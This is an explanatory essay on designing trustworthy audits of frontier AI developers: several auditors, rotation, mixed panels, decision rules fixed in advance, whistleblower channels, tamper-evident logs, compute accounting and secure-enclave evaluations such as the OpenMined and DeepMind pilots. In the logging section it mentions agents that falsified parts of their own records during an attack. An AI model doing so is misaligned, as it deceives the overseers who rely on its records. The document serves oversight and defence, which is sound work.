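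Data from the developer is the most dangerous shared cause of error among auditors, because skill can't make up for records that none of them has seen. OpenAI at first selected about 285 transcripts for the Hugging Face investigation. Three teams reading only those transcripts would have missed the same records as one team. Similarly, the *Financial Times* reported in 2020 that EY, the auditor of the collapsed payments company Wirecard, had relied for years on documents from Wirecard and a trustee without asking the bank directly whether the company's cash was there. A second auditor who accepted the same documents would have added almost nothing. Each AI auditor should draw its own sample from the complete records.

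OpenAI's four embedded assessors mostly answer different questions. This lets them cover more subjects, but it gives little protection if one team makes a mistake, because no other team is doing the same work.

### Rotation

Rotating auditors removes the need to trust one auditor to stay independent through a long relationship with a company. An auditor who knows that a successor will soon read the same records has a reason to be careful, and the successor has no past mistakes of their own to defend. In the European Union, listed companies must normally change audit firms after ten years, though countries can allow longer. US rules require only the lead partners to change, not the firm.

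The disadvantage of rotation is that a new auditor knows less about the developer. If three auditors served three-year terms and one was replaced each year, there would always be two who knew the developer well. But rotation will do little good if only three organisations are qualified and they take turns. Each would expect to inherit the others' clients and might avoid embarrassing them.

### Panels of people who distrust each other

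If everyone on the panel that interprets the auditors' findings shares an outlook, the public has to trust that outlook. A mixed panel for the filters might include a biosecurity expert who favours delay, an engineer who thinks the danger is exaggerated, and a critic of the evaluators. Each would have a reason to check the others' arguments, and a conclusion that all three accepted would be more convincing than one from three like-minded people.

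A panel that includes both people who are worried about AI and people who are sceptical of the risk may never agree. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked people from both groups to discuss the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. After eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate had fallen from 25 percent to 20 percent, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.1 percent to 0.12 percent. A panel deciding on a release should therefore expect some disagreement to remain, and it needs a way to decide despite it.

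A panel with no rule for breaking ties can deadlock, as the US Federal Election Commission shows. The commission has six members, no more than three from one party, and needs four votes to open an investigation, so it often does nothing when the parties disagree. A tie on an AI panel would have the same effect as a decision to release the model, unless the panel's rules said that a tie meant delay.

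In international arbitration, each side typically appoints one arbitrator, and the two sides or their arbitrators agree on a neutral chair, who breaks ties. Albert Jan van den Berg (2010) examined about 150 decisions in disputes between investors and governments and found 34 dissents, nearly all from the arbitrator appointed by the losing side. This suggests that arbitrators often vote for the side that appointed them, which leaves the chair to decide close cases. AI companies and their critics could each appoint a member of a panel in the same way, but both would need to trust the chair.

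### Decision rules fixed in advance

A panel that chooses its criteria after seeing the results can justify almost any conclusion. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their questions, measurements and criteria beforehand, as medical researchers do. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Only 2 of 25 did after 2000, when researchers had to declare their main measure in advance. Other changes may have contributed, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

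A rule that sets a threshold should also specify which data to use and how to calculate the result. Anthropic's rule didn't, and METR's estimates of the company's speed-up fell on both sides of its warning threshold, depending on the analysis.

The rule must also specify how many auditors have to object to stop a release. Suppose each of the three independent auditors misses 30 percent of dangers and raises a false alarm about 10 percent of safe models.

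| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One objection stops the release | 2.7% | 27.1% |
| Two objections stop the release | 21.6% | 2.8% |

A better rule for the filters would require any auditor who objects to hand over the successful attack, and another auditor to try to repeat it within a few days. A single repeatable attack would then be enough to stop the release, and most false alarms would be caught because they couldn't be repeated. The rule is harder to apply to the risk of losing control of a model, because an objection may rest on an auditor's judgement of ambiguous behaviour.

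Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to change direction when something unexpected turns up. The two aims are compatible if the auditor can add tests to the plan but can't drop any after seeing the results. A danger found in an added test should count, even if the model passed every test in the original plan.

### Finding what the developer leaves out

Readers of a redacted report have to trust whoever approved the cuts. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full report to an oversight body that can also inspect the audit. The public then has to trust that body, and officials might leak the report or use it against a company they dislike. Also giving the full report to a few legislators from both main parties would make it harder for either party to misuse or bury a finding.

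Employees may know about things that were never written down. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies and found that employees exposed about 17 percent of them and auditors 10 percent. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, pushed out or given a substantially different job as a result.

Protecting employees who report problems matters because many people usually know about a serious one. Suppose a company promised to test its filters with two weeks of attacks but stopped after four days, and 20 engineers know this. If each has a 5 percent chance of telling the auditor, the chance that at least one will is 64 percent. If fear of dismissal cuts each engineer's chance to 2 percent, that figure falls to 33 percent. Reports should therefore go to somebody outside the company who can receive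 them without revealing who made them.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest rewards for whistleblowers, which at AAL-4 would cover reports of hidden computing. The SEC pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Rewards might attract false or exaggerated reports, so the auditor would need other evidence before acting on any report.

The developer can still refuse to show the auditor something. In financial auditing, an auditor who can't get enough evidence must qualify the opinion, or decline to give one if the gap could affect the accounts as a whole. Brundage and colleagues would go a little further and count an unjustified refusal against the developer. Suppose half of developers have something to hide and refuse a certain request 50 percent of the time, while the other half refuse it 10 percent of the time to protect trade secrets.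 A developer that refuses would then have an 83 percent chance of having something to hide, up from 50 percent. If both groups refused equally often, the auditor would learn nothing from a refusal. Brundage and colleagues therefore want arbitration for disputed refusals.

The auditor also has to state its conclusion plainly. In April 2020, after a special investigation of Wirecard, KPMG reported that it couldn't get enough evidence to verify much of the company's business. Before the report came out, Wirecard had told investors that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence. An AI audit contract could prevent a similar misunderstanding by specifying the wording in advance, such as "We could not examine the filters, so nobody should rely on them."

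### Checking without trusting the checker

An outsider can verify part of an audit without relying on the auditor's word, most simply by repeating a test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record their procedures and evidence well enough for another team to do this. Models can answer the same question differently each time, so the second team should compare failure rates rather than single answers. That team also needs the same version of the model and its filters.

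A tamper-evident log shows whether somebody has changed a record after it was written. Each new entry includes a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before. Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint, which then no longer matches the copy in the next entry. If the developer regularly sends the latest fingerprint to an outsider, it can't secretly recalculate the fingerprints to hide a change. Such logs would help detect tampering by models as well as managers, since agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified small parts of their own records. But a log can't reveal an event that nobody recorded, or an entry that was false when it was written.

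Compute accounting compares the computing power a company has with the work it says it did. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, and its declared jobs account for 92 percent of their time in one month. The other 8 percent is equivalent to 8,000 chips running all month, which could perform about 8 × 10²⁴ calculations if each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ a second. That is roughly a twelfth of the 10²⁶ calculations at which membership would become compulsory in Thomas's design for an AI self-regulatory organisation. Idle time might explain the gap, but the auditor should ask about it. An auditor could use this method to find a large hidden training run, but would struggle to find a short one that removed a model's safeguards, because that takes far less computing. The auditor also needs to get the number of chips from somebody other than the developer, such as the chip supplier. Brundage and colleagues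 call effective compute accounting technically challenging, and expect auditors at lower assurance levels to take the developer's figures on trust.

A secure enclave lets an evaluator test a model without the developer handing it over or the evaluator revealing its questions, which the developer could train the model to answer. The enclave is a protected area of a computer where the chip encrypts everything in memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software running inside, using a secret key the manufacturer built in. Both sides check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on, then send in the model and the questions, encrypted. The enclave releases only the agreed results and shuts down.

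### The OpenMined trials

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which was very small. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. The process took 28 minutes on a joint call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took just over one minute, and people spent the rest of the call agreeing on what to run.

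The trial showed that two organisations could approve and run a joint test, but it couldn't establish that either would trust the system with real secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says the trial missed this central milestone.

Google DeepMind took part in a pilot, announced in August 2026, in which evaluators couldn't see the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and Google couldn't see the evaluators' prompts, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on dangerous topics such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, using reserved prompts that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test of harmful content with its own private prompts.

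This is real progress, but the evaluators still had to trust several companies. An enclave normally protects its users unless the chip maker and the cloud company work together against them. In this pilot the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) adds that Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. Some of Google's code was also closed to inspection, a limitation AVERI knowingly accepted. An evaluator who suspected Google of cheating would want another company to host the enclave, though Google might be reluctant to send a valuable model there.

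The pilot used a single Nvidia chip, while the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle now is the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. Both sides must approve code before it runs, so enclaves suit a fixed list of questions better than testing by attackers who keep changing their approach. Enclaves also provide no check on whether the questions were good.

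OpenMined shares funders with the organisations it might help to check. It thanks Coefficient Giving for years of support, and Google and Microsoft for early funding. This matters less than it would for an evaluator, because outsiders can inspect OpenMined's main software.

### Whether good design makes the people unimportant

Gujarat provides the best evidence that the design of an audit system can matter more than who does the audits, because the same firms reported more honestly under the new system. But they were taking pollution readings, which leave little room for judgement.

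These arrangements do less to make up for a lack of skill. Three auditors who each miss 70 percent of weaknesses would together miss 34 percent, even if their mistakes were independent. A single auditor who missed 30 percent would do better.

Every arrangement also leaves somebody with power over the result.

| Arrangement | Trust it removes | Who could still distort the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
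| Separate standard-setter and tester | That a tester won't weaken its own standard | Whoever writes the standard |
| Several auditors | That one auditor is skilled and honest | Whoever picks them and supplies their data |
| Rotation | That a long relationship hasn't made the auditor lenient | Whoever chooses the successor |
| Mixed panel | That one outlook is right | Whoever appoints the chair |
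| Fixed decision rules | That the panel won't move the threshold | Whoever writes the rules or grants exceptions |
| Full report to an authority | That the developer's redactions are fair | Officials who read it |
| Employee channel | That managers will disclose problems | Whoever receives the reports |
| Adverse conclusion after a refusal | That withheld evidence is harmless | Whoever decides that a refusal was justified |
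| Logs, compute accounting and enclaves | That nobody altered the records or copied the secrets | Whoever makes the chips, runs the logs or checks the signatures |

The person who appoints the auditors can undo much of the benefit of having several. Suppose ten organisations are qualified and three of them are lenient. Someone who wanted a favourable result could appoint those three, whereas a random draw of three would pick them less than 1 percent of the time. But somebody would still have to decide which organisations qualified, and could fill the list with lenient ones.

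Shifting reliance to another person is still worthwhile if that person has less to gain from a false result or is easier to check. An official who writes a public rule for every developer has less opportunity to favour one of them than an evaluator who writes a private report. Outsiders can also read the rule and object before anyone applies it. Dividing the remaining powers helps too. If one body appoints the panel, another writes the rules and a third keeps the logs, a developer would have to influence more people, though a government that controlled all three could still sway the result alone.

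Judgement matters most where standards are unsettled, as they still are for much of frontier AI. A panel can apply a rule that filters must withstand a skilled team's attacks for two weeks, but it can't apply a similar rule to METR's estimate of the share of Anthropic's acceleration that AI caused, because there is no agreed way to measure it. If three auditors gave different figures, averaging them wouldn't show which auditor had understood the evidence. The panel would have to read their reasoning and decide, so its members would need to be able to follow the argument and willing to tell a developer that it had lost.
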